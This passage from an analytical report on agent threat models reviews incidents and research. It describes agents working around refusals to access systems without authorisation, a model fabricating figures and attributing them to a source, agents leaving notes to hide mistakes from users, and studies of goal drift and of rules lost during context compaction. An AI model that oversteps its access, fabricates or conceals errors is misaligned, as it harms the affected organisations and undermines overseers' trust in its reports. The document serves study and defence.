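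OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is still good evidence for the argument about obstacles, because the agent was working on an ordinary research question, nobody had asked it to test security, and it responded to a refusal by finding another route.

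The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases are more ambiguous. Both arose in evaluations of the models' security skills, where breaking into systems is part of the task. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), a misconfiguration had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company through such a connection may have misunderstood where its task ended. Even Anthropic's own descriptions of the cause have varied, as discussed earlier under attribution.

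There is less evidence for the Gemini case. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life mentions it in a few lines of *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* and calls it the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test to enter real systems. That claim is doubtful because Anthropic's cases began in April.

The incident with the earnings figures looks most like specification gaming. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* says that the model couldn't retrieve the figures even with the key, then made them up and attributed them to the website the user had asked for. The answer had the right form and a plausible source, so a user might have had no reason to doubt it.

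News coverage doesn't always separate such cases from attacks. The Spanish breach in Help Net Security's headline involved an agent that reportedly entered a company's network, altered personal records and took invoice data. Spain's data protection authority blamed an agent acting "on its own", but also treated the case as a sign of AI-supported attacks. An agent can carry out every step by itself while working for a criminal, so the case doesn't belong in the table without evidence that this agent wasn't.

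### Noticing and telling

In the Medicare case, up to 55 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded what had happened. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed the agency, and the email then sat for about 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* emphasises the 84 days between the first access and the email.

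OpenAI did not notice the incident for the first 55 days of that total, a delay that better monitoring might have shortened. The other 29 days passed before OpenAI decided to tell the agency, and a deadline could have shortened that wait. Even if OpenAI had emailed the agency on the day it recorded the incident, the agency would still have waited almost eight weeks.

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it reviewed its records of "billions" of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. If the agents at Hugging Face had been less conspicuous, OpenAI might not have found the Medicare incident, which was much harder to notice.

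Organisations often don't notice when an agent accesses their data without permission. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that none of the affected Indian organisations detected the access, and that the AI companies raised the alarm in every disclosed case. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* says only that most of them were unaware. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that the advisory from CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, didn't say how many organisations or records were involved. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate from it.

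The Indian cases also show why breaches of confidentiality are easy to miss. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece on the advisory, points out that nothing visibly breaks when somebody reads a file. A company can keep shipping goods while an outsider reads its bids. The Hugging Face case is the exception in the table because the victim noticed within days, but hundreds of agents had joined that attack.

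New rules may shorten some of these delays. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six incident reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and Tom's Hardware adds that the same applies to cases affecting a third party. That would explain why the six reports left out the Medicare incident.

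### Why most known cases come from tests

Apart from some of the coding accidents described earlier, most of the well-known cases happened while AI companies were training or testing their models. OpenAI describes even the Medicare research as an internal evaluation. A sceptic could conclude that these are laboratory accidents with little relevance to a company that uses an agent to check invoices.

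This point has some merit. Developers give unreleased models difficult tasks, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and run them an enormous number of times. If a hypothetical review of a billion runs found 1,000 serious incidents, the rate would be one in a million. At that rate, an agent that handled 24,000 invoices a year would cause about one serious incident every 42 years.

But developers also keep detailed records and have staff who search them. Few companies with an invoice agent would go back through all its decisions, so the large share of test cases partly reflects who has been looking. The invented rate would also count only what security reviewers recognise as serious, and a waived delivery record would probably not qualify.

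Some cases come from ordinary use. In March an employee at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the employee's approval, and a colleague who followed its advice exposed sensitive data to engineers not authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

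According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer should have checked the answer. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the agent had also posted without approval. Nothing suggests that the bad advice served a misaligned objective. It looks like an ordinary error with a serious effect on confidentiality, which is what the Princeton researchers warned about. Futurism also mentions at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025 after an AI coding tool made faulty changes. Outages are hard to miss, so they also provide little evidence about failures that are harder to notice.

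### Two kinds of published rate

Surveys suggest that problems in ordinary use are common. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, a company that sells identity security, in which 39% of respondents reported that agents had accessed unauthorised systems and a third reported access to inappropriate data.

These figures don't show how many cases began with an attack, and SailPoint benefits from concern about the problem. They also measure the share of respondents who reported at least one event, which can be high even if agents seldom misbehave. For example, if a company's agents take 100,000 actions a year and access an unauthorised system once in every 200,000 actions on average, the company has a 39% chance of at least one such event that year.

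OpenAI has published rates for a narrower behaviour, in which agents leave themselves instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. These appeared in some of the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training so that it could carry on with long tasks later. In one example reported by Mediafax, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and not telling the user unless asked. OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the monitored summaries for Sol and 0.27% of those for the later GPT-6 Astra.

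This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because concealing an invented figure is close to a quiet failure. The eightfold drop also suggests that such behaviour can become less common from one model to the next. However, the figures come from training, not customers' use, and include only what OpenAI's monitoring detected. The rate would also fall if a model's summaries concealed mistakes in subtler wording. The rates don't measure how often users received false information. According to Gulf News, OpenAI cautions that its six incident reports aren't evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

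### The failures that nobody counts

The number of reported failures depends on how many occur, what share people notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose 100 loud failures and 100 quiet ones occur in a year. Suppose also that people notice 90% of the loud failures and 5% of the quiet ones, and report half of what they notice. The public record would contain 45 loud failures and two or three quiet ones, although the two kinds were equally common.

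These numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias is hard to dispute. Quiet failures are by definition difficult to notice, so the record will undercount them more than it undercounts deleted databases. The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, in which 19% of the entries had no attacker, has the same bias.

CERT-In learned of the cases in the Indian advisory from the AI companies, so the advisory is limited evidence that victims notice almost nothing. Organisations that caught an agent themselves could be missing from the sample. This is less of a concern in India than elsewhere, because organisations there must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, and the agency should have heard if many had caught such agents. But an organisation that saw an unauthorised login might not have known that an agent was behind it.

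Other biases inflate the count. A rogue agent is more newsworthy than a careless employee, and journalists may describe a criminal's tool as if it had acted without instructions. But correcting such errors would mostly remove highly publicized cases from the record, without adding the less conspicuous ones that are missing.

In the known cases, deliberate attackers do far more damage than agents that weren't attacked. Eurasia Review cites a campaign in September in which attackers used AI to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries through flaws in print-management software, many more victims than the table lists. This justifies spending on ordinary defences first, but it doesn't show how often attackers hijack a company's own agent, which would be the closer comparison for a threat model.

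An operator also can't work out from the bias how many quiet failures it has missed. To find out, it has to audit its own agent's work, as described earlier, which requires records of that work.

CERT-In advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days. That would have covered the Medicare incident, but perhaps not a case in which a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates that case to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026, more than 200 days later, as the discovery date of what appears to be the same case. The invoice company could also discover an error after the relevant logs were gone if it kept logs for six months and compared payments with deliveries once a year.

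## Why do some argue for keeping ethics and security apart?

Agents sometimes harm an organisation when nobody has attacked them, but that alone doesn't make the harm a security matter. A badly built staircase also hurts people, but fixing it is a job for a carpenter rather than a security guard. Separatists, who want to keep ethics and security apart, would say much the same about a misaligned agent.

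### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort harms by intent. They call an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs or goals are uncertain, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks and preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore needs an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. The speed-seeking invoice agent threatens an asset, the company's money, and its power to waive checks is arguably a vulnerability. But there is no adversary, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the causes of safety failures.

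Proponents of the division illustrate it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to detect errors. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes like Eve's, Alice and Bob need a code calculated with a secret key that only they hold.

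The invoice agent doesn't fit neatly as either an adversary or noise. It has no intent to deceive anyone, but unlike noise, it may work around a restriction. If the company stops it from waiving the delivery record, it may start accepting flimsy proof of delivery.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, also distinguish accidents from attacks, but they start with what each field protects. Safety keeps a system from harming the world around it, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Whether the invoice agent is a safety or a security problem then depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the agent, the company's accounts lie outside it and the false payments are a safety failure. If the system is the company's whole payment operation, the agent is damaging it from within, but there is still no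 malicious outsider.

The separation has precedents. Negotiators dealt with nuclear accidents and nuclear sabotage in separate treaties, and a US research programme on safe machine learning excluded defending systems against adversaries. But Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover both safety and security. They worry that academics will ask for "AI safety" rules intending to include security, and that policymakers will read the term more narrowly and leave security out. Lin and colleagues also call for an integrated approach. So although both papers class the misaligned agent as a safety problem, neither supports leaving it out of a company's plans.

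In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, internet security engineer Rescorla (2026) calls the division between malicious and non-malicious input conventional but not universal. He gives the example of users whose innocent request is refused and who try again with a sob story about losing their job. They are manipulating the model, but few people would call them attackers.

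### Ethical agents that are insecure, and the reverse

An agent can behave ethically without being secure. In the table below, an agent is secure if it stays within its operator's limits on information and systems, and ethical if most people would approve of what it does.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Pays suppliers what the company owes them and guards their prices | Leaks its operator's records to a newspaper to expose illegal dumping |
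| Unethical | Writes convincing bills for a fraudster's fake company and keeps his secrets | Uses an executive's private emails to blackmail him |

An agent used for fraud can still meet its user's security needs. It obeys him, its records are accurate for his purposes, and nobody else can read them, which makes the fraud harder to uncover.

The company that dumped the chemicals has suffered a breach of confidentiality, even if the leak served a good cause. Its security team would want to close the route the agent used, because contract prices could leak to a rival the same way.

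The table shows that a security team can't infer whether an agent is secure from whether it is ethical, or the reverse. It doesn't show that a threat model should leave out misaligned objectives, because it sorts agents by ethics rather than by whether they serve their authorised purpose. Both agents that harm their operators are in the insecure column, as a security team would expect.

### Can an auditor check the rule?

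People who want to keep ethics and security apart argue that a security rule should produce the same result whoever applies it. "Pay only accounts on the approved list" meets that standard because a program can compare each account number with the list. "Treat suppliers fairly" doesn't, because one auditor may think it unfair to pay small suppliers on the last day the contract allows, while another may think it ordinary business.

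Rescorla gives the harder example of some Chinese models that refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Some designers see that material as undesirable content to filter out, while critics and historians see the filter as censorship. If a threat model required "ethical answers", engineers who disagreed about the massacre would also disagree about whether the filter was a security control or a security failure.

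Security people can often protect a rule without judging whether it is right. In a dispute over jailbreaking that Qi and colleagues discuss, critics point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. A security tester can reply, without any opinion about what the model ought to refuse, that the developer wanted the guardrail to hold and it didn't.

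This is a persuasive argument against putting "ethical" in a threat model, but security rules are less precise than it implies. The legal definition of integrity depends on the word "improper", and an incident team has to decide which of an agent's actions are "significant". People can apply such rules because somebody has the authority to settle doubtful cases, and a security rule needs that authority more than it needs a program that can check it.

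### A tendency is not a barrier

A well-trained model usually refuses improper requests, but an attacker can keep asking. If the model refuses 999 requests in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, a payment system that rejects unlisted accounts will reject all 1,000 attempts.

Qi and colleagues explain why safety and security engineers assess risk differently. Accident rates are fairly stable, so safety engineers can estimate them from past data. An attacker who finds a fault that occurs by chance once in a million times may be able to trigger it every time, so security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case.

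This is why several organizations that filed comments with NIST wanted a fixed rule outside the model instead of relying on the model's refusals. Wallsten and Oh Lam name Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum among them. CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security software, but that doesn't affect the calculation above.

The argument is about the last column of the threat model, which lists what the operator does about each threat. "We chose a model with good values" is a poor entry there, at least on its own. But the argument is no reason to leave misaligned objectives out of the first column, which lists what could go wrong. If a model's good behaviour is only a tendency, the operator has more reason to plan for its failure. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, and he applies this even where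 nobody is attacking. An engineer who follows that practice has already included the misaligned agent in her threat model, even if she lists it under another name.

A tendency also protects better against accidents than against attackers. If retraining cut the invoice agent's bad payments in a test from 15 in 500 to 5 in 500, the expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $2,400 a month to $800. But a thief using a hidden instruction might still succeed as easily as before. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that safety training reduces accidental harm even though jailbreaks get around it, and they recommend judging its effect on accidents separately from its effect on attacks.

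### The cost of a wider remit

Security teams have limited time, so checking whether an agent writes to suppliers respectfully leaves less time to test it for prompt injection. Lin and colleagues warn that, without a clear distinction, research efforts can become "diluted" and policy responses misaligned with the risks. They want funders to see how much money goes to work on accidents and how much to work on attacks.

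In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) also argues that protection against attackers should come first, with ethics and alignment built on top of it. If the data and software around a model are poorly protected, an attacker can manipulate it even if its developers trained it to respect human values. Tallam is affiliated with a security company as well as a university, but the advice is sensible for the invoice company. There is little point in refining the agent's judgement about delivery records while anyone can copy its key. The company would still need to work on alignment afterwards.

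The amount of extra work a wider remit creates depends on what the company adds. Checking 50 waivers at 15 minutes each takes about 12 hours and would probably catch the speed-seeking agent. If "alignment" also covers bias, political balance, tone and the good of society, the work has no obvious limit. The dilution argument is therefore strong against including alignment in the ethical sense, but fairly weak against adding a single row for misaligned objectives.

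Another argument for keeping them apart is that they require different skills. Qi and colleagues observe that safety work often calls for knowledge of how technology affects society, while security work calls for thinking like an adversary. A penetration tester, who is hired to break into systems, may have no special insight into fairness but is probably good at working out how an agent could get an invoice closed without proof of delivery.

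### Who has the mandate?

One argument for keeping them apart is that treating an ethical disagreement as a security matter can let the security team settle it. To respond to theft, a company's security team can lock accounts, read logs and cut off access, often at short notice and without much explanation. Suppose the finance and sales directors disagree about whether the agent should pay small suppliers early. If somebody calls this a security matter, the head of security may end the argument by blocking the payments, although it isn't her job to decide how the company treats its suppliers.

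Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes, and the disputes that followed were largely about which questions count as security questions.

On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was addressing those subjects through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

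This is close to what separatists recommend. The government took away from a security body two subjects on which people's values differ, and left them with civilian programmes. Critics saw this as a loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told journalists that he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. LBC reports that he also complained that the government had promised to tackle such harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether a plan to address them still existed. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's scientists, because advanced AI models have weaknesses that could endanger national security. The Center for Data Innovation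 made the opposite complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), saying that the institute was still too concerned with risk and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute".

It is hard to tell how much difference the British change made in practice. Kyle said at the time that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. If the chair was right, the institute had less work on bias to lose than its critics feared.

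The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. This is a political version of the objection to mandates raised by those who want to keep ethics and security apart. He also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

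In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because the secretary had promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators. A month later, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a more favourable response, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

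Both cases support the separatists' view that the word "security" affects who decides a question and which questions get attention. But neither government classed misaligned models as an ethics issue rather than a security one. Kyle warned in the letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that the country must not ignore this. The renamed British institute went on to test agents for unsanctioned actions. In the US, MeriTalk described CAISI's January 2026 request for information as part of a push to move NIST's AI work away from existential risk and towards security practices. The request still included misaligned objectives.

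### Defining security by authorised purpose

The main reply to those who want to keep ethics and security apart is that identifying a misaligned objective requires no ethical premise. The company told its agent to pay what it owes, but the agent prioritises speed instead. An auditor can establish this by comparing payments with deliveries, whatever she thinks about how businesses should treat their suppliers.

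Two papers from 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, define agent security along these lines. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, call an agent's action secure only if it has four properties. For the invoice agent they would mean roughly the following:

- Source authorisation: the agent takes commands only from people and systems that the company has authorised, so a line of text in an invoice can't give it orders.
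- Task alignment: its overall objective is one that somebody with authority gave it.
- Action alignment: each action serves that objective.
- Data isolation: information goes only where the company's permissions allow.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers too often judge an action by whether it looks harmful. One of them went through all 45 malicious tasks in two prompt-injection benchmarks and, for each, came up with an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same thing. For example, moving $30,000 in amounts below $10,000 looks like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but a person with a daily transfer limit might do it to pay the deposit on a house. The scenarios are one researcher's inventions and vary in plausibility, but they cast doubt on whether anyone could recognise a breach without knowing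 who authorised the action and why.

Neither definition requires an attacker. This is surprising in the *Framework* paper, because its threat model describes only attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities. In one of its examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients, and the assistant adds a skillet to the order because the recipe recommends a particular pan. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation of task alignment and point out that no outside source commanded it. When an agent generates a new objective for itself, such as avoiding shutdown, they count a violation of both task alignment and source authorisation, because an agent has no authority to set its own goals.

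Their formal definition makes the attacker even less important. Let *o* be the objective in the user's request and **O** the set of objectives that the agent may pursue. Let *T* be 1 if the agent's conduct so far serves *o*, and let *A* be 1 if its next action does. The action is secure if and only if all of these hold:

1. *o* is in **O**, and *T* = 1;
2. *A* = 1;
3. every source that instructed the agent is authenticated, or *A* = 1;
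4. every flow of information is permitted.

The third condition can never fail on its own, because the second already requires *A* = 1. This redundancy is probably a slip, since it conflicts with another of the paper's examples, in which a recipe website contains instructions for the assistant on which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call that a breach even though the purchase serves the user's objective. Taken literally, though, the formula does not test whether anyone attacked the agent.

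The definitions can't yet serve as a test because nobody can calculate *T* and *A* reliably. The paper calls them "oracle functions", which specify what a perfect checker would need to know, and suggests that a language model could act as an approximate judge. It also concedes that actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a folder and later open that folder to everyone, and each step could pass the check for action alignment. Similarly, a judge that examined the invoice agent's waivers one at a time might approve them all.

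### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent's authorised purpose includes unwritten limits. Those who want to keep ethics and security apart can object that applying these limits requires the vague judgements that a checkable rule was supposed to avoid.

Some unwritten limits are easy to apply. Siu and colleagues describe a coding agent that deletes the production database to free up space on a full disk. Permission to free up space plainly doesn't include permission to destroy the company's live data, so no written rule is needed. In another example, a support agent investigating why one user can't log in decides to change the password rules for other users in the organisation. Its task would justify looking up that user's account, but not changing the rules for others.

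A waived delivery record is harder to judge. The waiver serves the company's purpose if the goods have arrived and only the paperwork is missing, so a judge would have to know how much proof this company wants before it pays, and sensible companies could differ on that.

But the finance director has the authority to say how much risk the company will accept, because it is the company's money. Nobody in the company has the same standing to say what fairness requires. The company could also test how clear its limits are by having two managers separately accept or reject the same 40 past waivers. Suppose they both accept 28, both reject 6 and disagree about the other 6. An auditor can treat waivers like the 6 they both rejected as breaches of an unwritten limit. The 6 disagreements show that the company hasn't decided what it will accept in those cases, and it should write a rule before it blames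 the agent.

The managers should answer before a loss, because once the company has paid for goods that never arrived, everyone will remember the limit as having been obvious.

### When the operator's purpose is harmful

The fraudster's agent is a more serious test of the reply. It serves its authorised purpose perfectly, so it would count as aligned and secure under a definition based only on that purpose.

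Siu and colleagues use the set **O** to avoid this result. They say the model's safety training approximates the boundary of **O**, and that a request outside **O**, such as one for a biological weapon, violates task alignment even when it comes from an authorised user. If **O** excludes fraud, the fraudster's request is a security violation too. But deciding what **O** contains is partly an ethical decision, and in practice the model's developer makes much of it through training. Few people would object to excluding biological weapons, but a developer could exclude questions about Tiananmen Square in the same way. The definition is therefore less free of ethics than the main reply requires.

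An operator can avoid the ethical question by asking whose threat model it is writing. For the company with the invoice agent, **O** can be the set of objectives that the company authorises. The fraudster's victims can list him in their own threat models as an ordinary attacker who uses an agent, and the developer can list him as a customer who breaks its terms of use. None of them has to settle a disputed ethical question, and the victims' and developer's threat models still cover the fraud.

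On this view, a fraudster's threat model would list an agent that reports him to the police. This sounds odd but is harmless, because a threat model covers what its owner wants to protect, whether or not the owner deserves protection.

The question of whether anyone should serve the authorised purpose at all stays outside security. That includes whether the company should pay small suppliers late, whether an agent should expose its operator's crimes, and what a model should refuse to do for anybody. Directors, legislators, courts and model developers have to answer those questions, and a security team has no special claim to decide them. Siu and colleagues similarly treat alignment, meaning that a model recognises harmful objectives, as something that complements security but can't replace it.

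The same behaviour can be a security problem or an ethical one, depending on what the company authorised. Suppose the invoice agent demands extra proof from suppliers with foreign names. If the company's policy is to treat all suppliers alike, the agent is departing from its authorised purpose, and an auditor can look for the pattern as she would for waivers on slow checks. If the company asked for the extra proof, the agent is doing its job, and the complaint belongs with the directors or a court.

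## How does an agent's behaviour drift?

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does in similar situations. Suppose the invoice agent waives the requirement for a delivery record on 3% of invoices in January and 6% in July, though no week looks very different from the one before. The agent has drifted if the invoices are of the same kind as in January. But the increase may instead come from a large new supplier that never sends delivery receipts, with the agent treating invoices as it always did.

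An agent's behaviour can drift even though its model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment. What the model does next also depends on its context, which is all the text it has been given at that point, including its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. The context can grow, lose a rule, or fill up with the agent's old notes and other agents' output. Behaviour can also drift because somebody replaces the model or one of its tools. An agent that handled every invoice in a fresh session, with no memory and unchanged parts, would not drift, though its behaviour would still vary from run to run.

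### Long contexts

An agent that works on one task for a long time builds up a record of its own actions, and it may start to repeat the pattern in that record instead of following its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this with an agent that managed a simulated investment firm's portfolio one quarter at a time. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. Messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds.

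The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a run without pressure. An agent scored 0.2 if the share of its budget spent on stocks that served its goal fell from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs of each version, and all four drifted. When profit was the assigned goal and the prompt simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the assigned goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, removed nearly all of this drift.

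The firmer prompt helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the researchers told it to first pursue profit as a step towards its emissions goal, then return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. A company does something similar when it tells its invoice agent to clear a backlog quickly and then resume the normal checks. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and more so after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The agents were generally worse at selling stocks they should no longer hold than at choosing new ones.

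Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. The agents drifted more as these strings accumulated, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. This suggests that an agent copies patterns from its own record. If so, the invoice agent would treat fifty waivers in its context as examples to follow when it reaches the next late receipt.

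The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but in their summary they name pattern-matching as the primary mechanism. They also concede that real agents are unlikely to face such stark choices or such persistent pressure.

Newer models drift much less under the pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They recalculated the score every quarter so that a model could recover. A score of 0 meant that all the money served the assigned goal, and 1 meant that none did. Over 30 quarters of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift.

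The results changed when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that also included a planned change of goal.

Some of this drift may not be a change of goal. Several models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt explicitly told the agents to use the entire budget, including stocks they already held, but it could equally be poor execution. GPT-5-mini also fell short when the researchers left that requirement out of the prompt, so some apparent drift can be a misunderstanding.

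The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to rank patients in an emergency room, putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed them to rank by medical need. Most of the models that took over from a drifted agent here recovered fully. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simply easier than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations of each kind and didn't test that explanation. (Many people would prefer the agent that drifted. The score measures departure from the operator's purpose, whatever one thinks of the purpose.)

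In a further experiment, the agents pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, leaving the rest of the record in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not. Suppose the finance manager explains, halfway through a long session, that "clear" means "decide on", and the invoice agent keeps approving invoices. She might conclude that it has a misaligned objective when it is only continuing an old pattern. Correcting the instruction and then starting a new session would be a better test of the cause.

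### Lost limits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around an agent periodically replaces the older part of its history with a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and they design it to preserve what the agent needs to finish its task. A rule from the start of the session may seem outdated, and the summary may leave it out.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that must never email anyone outside the company. Early on, a user asks it to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. Thousands of tokens later, the software summarises the history and leaves out the rule. When the user repeats the same request, the same model sends the contract.

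Chen built nine tasks of this kind and ran them on seven models. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, and two of them did so in 59%. When the models were never given the rule, they acted against it in 47% of runs, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

The evidence on the cause is stronger for summarised histories than for long contexts. For five of the models, Chen checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it. Chen also gave one model a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. That model had also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens,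 so length alone did not explain the failures, though many agents work with far longer histories.

Violations of a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose most, by 50 percentage points on average. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models tend to respect those norms without being told. The invoice company's demand for a delivery record is similarly vulnerable to drift, since nothing in a model's training would make it insist on this company's paperwork.

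Where the rule was placed also mattered. Some software always keeps the system prompt when it summarises, and rules placed there did not decay. In the same test, violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

Chen set the software to write very short summaries and chose requests whose natural completion would break the rule, so the 30% is not a rate for ordinary use. The violation rate was 28% with 15-word summaries and 7% with summaries of up to 300 words. The risk grew with repeated compaction, and after four rounds the agents broke the rule in 78% of runs.

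The assistant's goal hasn't changed here. It is still trying to do what the user asks, but it has lost the rule that should stop it. Each loss is sudden, unlike most drift, but nobody sees it happen. A company with many long sessions would lose the rule in a few of them at a time, so its overall rate of violations could rise gradually, with no single date on which something broke.

### Memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so a mistaken note can affect later sessions. The invoice agent, for example, waived Acme's checks because of a note it had saved months before. Notes can also become less accurate over time. "Acme delivered despite a missing record" might be shortened to "Acme's missing records are harmless" when the agent's memory is tidied. And once the agent stops asking the warehouse about Acme, it no longer receives the replies that could show the note is wrong.

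Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this kind of shortening semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a fact. They illustrate it with a hypothetical user who likes mildly spicy food. The agent summarises this as "likes spicy food", then as "loves very spicy food", and eventually suggests wings made with one of the hottest peppers there is. They distinguish semantic drift from procedural drift, in which an agent adopts a clumsy workaround as its standard method, and from goal drift, in which biases built up in memory move its behaviour away from its instructions. Only the last involves a changed goal. The paper proposes a design for safer memory but does not test it on agents.

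There is a little experimental evidence that memory can preserve a change after its source is removed. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's output stayed nearly as far from its starting point as it had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the changed behaviour, but this was one preliminary run, and the researchers acknowledge that the memories may only have changed the topics the agent wrote about, which would also increase the measured distance. The memory route is plausible, but neither paper measured how often a mistaken note changes what an agent does.

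### Other agents

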